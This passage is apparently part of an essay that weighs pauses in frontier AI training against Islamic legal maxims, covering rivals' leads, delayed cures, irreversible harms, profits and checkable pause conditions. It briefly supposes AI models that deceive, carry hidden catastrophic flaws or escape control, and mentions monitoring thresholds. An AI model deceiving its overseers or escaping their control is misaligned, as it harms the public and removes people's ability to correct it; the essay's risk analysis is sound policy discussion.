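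Anthropic's February decision to pause only when it has a clear lead reflects the same reasoning. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the November essay in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Whether a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how likely it is to let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer is ahead and would run a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a careless rival would run a 6% risk if it took the lead. A year's pause would halve the careful developer's risk to 1%. If the pause gives the rival a one in ten chance of overtaking, the overall risk falls from 2% to 1.5%, but if that chance is one in two, the overall risk rises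 to 3.5%. On these numbers, the pause reduces the overall risk only if the rival's chance of overtaking is below one in five.

A year's pause by one American company would probably fail this test, because the company's lead is shorter than a year. A six-week pause might pass. The objection is therefore strong against long pauses by a single developer and much weaker against short ones. It hardly applies to a pause that rivals make together.

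A jurist may also doubt that a rival's carelessness excuses a developer for going ahead. Al-Shatibi treated selling weapons to an enemy at war as forbidden, and a trader could hardly defend himself by saying that another trader would have sold them. The developer has a better case in one respect, because it claims that going ahead makes the catastrophe less likely, which the trader cannot claim. But every developer can make the same claim against its rivals. Since a company is a poor judge of its own carefulness, the claim carries weight only when outsiders can check who is careful.

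The answer also depends on who is asking the jurist. A single company asking about its own training must treat its rivals' actions as fixed. A government can bind all the companies in its territory, and two governments can together bind most frontier developers. Whether others will go ahead anyway therefore depends partly on what those governments choose to do.

An earlier paper, *Coordinated pausing* by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause, and the others would pause related work until they had met safety thresholds. Amodei thinks that embedded evaluators would make promises to pause verifiable, whereas the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot verify each other's promises. He adds that some kinds of coordination among competitors are legally difficult and need government support.

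Governments have shown that they can stop a model. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. It is less clear whether governments want a slowdown. Alongside Trump's refusal, Alberto quoted the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Alberto concluded that a slowdown was not going to happen. Since then the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline falls far short of a joint pause, but a joint pause would need a channel of that kind.

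### Patients who cannot wait

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a pause delays a cure, other families will lose people in the same way, and no later success will make up for those deaths.

The objection about patients is strong against a permanent halt but weaker against a short pause. On the earlier assumption that a year's delay fails to save 6 million lives, a six-week delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 11,600. A permanent halt has no realistic break-even point, because the lost lives add up every year, and only someone who thought catastrophe likely under any safeguards could accept it.

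Amodei expects more from AI in medicine than most people do, and he still thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That does not prove him right, but it shows that a developer who forecasts cures within ten years considers the delay worthwhile.

If a jurist classes the cures lost to a pause as a harm, the maxim no longer favours pausing when the two sides are equal, though the other arguments for a pause remain.

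### Harms that nobody can undo

A developer who pauses by mistake loses some time but can resume work, while one whose model escapes control may have no way to recover. This gives a reason to wait even when harm and benefit look about equal, because waiting keeps both choices open.

This also applies to harms short of extinction. Anthropic gave the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as one of its main reasons for the November delay. Once thieves have copied the weights, nobody can recover the copies. AbuTaleb and colleagues similarly argue that regulation of technology usually follows innovation, and that harms are much harder to undo once people have built their lives around the technology that causes them.

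Supporters of continuing can reply that a delay is irreversible for people who die before it ends, and that a pause could also cause permanent harm if an authoritarian state used the time to gain a lead it never gave up. Both replies are fair, and since either choice could cause permanent loss, a jurist still has to ask how likely each loss is.

Waiting also does no good unless people learn something while they wait. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its next model has a hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe. If three months of tests would find such a flaw half the time, waiting cuts the risk to 0.5%. If the tests would never find it, the risk is still 1% after the pause.

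Amodei uses this point to explain why he opposed a pause in 2023 and wants a slowdown now. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have taught researchers little. He thinks today's models can teach them a great deal. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September gives his view a little support, because the company used the time to find and fix real security flaws. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other companies use, so the pause made outsiders safer too. But nobody has yet shown that extra time helps as much with alignment, the problem of giving a model the goals its makers intend, as it does with software flaws.

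### Who bears the risk and who profits

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest listing on record, according to KTVU. If its models caused a catastrophe, the victims would include billions of people who own no shares in it. AbuTaleb and colleagues see the same pattern in AI as in social media, where companies make private fortunes and leave everyone else to bear the harm. They cite the Prophet's words that each person is a shepherd responsible for his flock, and count developers and executives among the shepherds.

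The maxims are fairly clear about profit. Under the Ottoman rule that barred incompetent physicians from practising, shareholders' losses from a pause should count for little against a danger to the public. But the public also includes patients and poor people whom growth would help, so the argument from distribution discounts the lost profits but not the lost cures.

It also applies to people who call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and has told investors about a $30 trillion market. A company in the lead has less to lose from a joint slowdown than one that is catching up, which may be why Chinese commentators were suspicious. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

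His question bears on the evidence as well as on fairness. Most of what outsiders know about the danger, the benefits and the quality of the safeguards comes from companies with a stake in the answer. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards. A judge would send somebody to check that the window owner's partition is high enough rather than take his word for it.

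### The premises that decide the verdict

The choice between safeguards and a pause depends first on whether a jurist gives the predicted catastrophe any weight. A jurist who still regards it as supposition weighs only the break-ins. They did little damage, and safeguards can probably prevent many of them, so every version of the maxim except the bare wording would let developers continue with safeguards. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to regard the catastrophe as supposition, because the forecast now extrapolates from actual events.

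The second premise is that a pause would make the catastrophe less likely. This requires that researchers can make good use of the time and that rivals don't use it to overtake. There is modest evidence that researchers could. The evidence that rivals would not overtake is good for a pause of weeks but poor for a long pause by one company. Whether they would overtake during a long pause by agreement is unknown, since nobody has tried one.

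The case for a pause also depends on which cures need a stronger model. If specialised systems and existing models can find most of them, a pause would sacrifice little, and even al-Raysuni's reader could accept it. If most of them need the next generation of models, the loss would be heavy, and a jurist who follows al-'Izz would want better evidence of the danger before agreeing.

Finally, the conditions must be ones that a developer can meet and an outsider can check. OpenAI proposes to set capability thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and to let developers past the first threshold if they can show that people are able to monitor the model. Perplexity can at least be measured, but OpenAI admits that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If the conditions are too vague, a developer can declare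 them met whenever it likes. If they require a proof that nobody knows how to give, the pause becomes a halt, and on present facts only the maxim's bare wording supports a halt.
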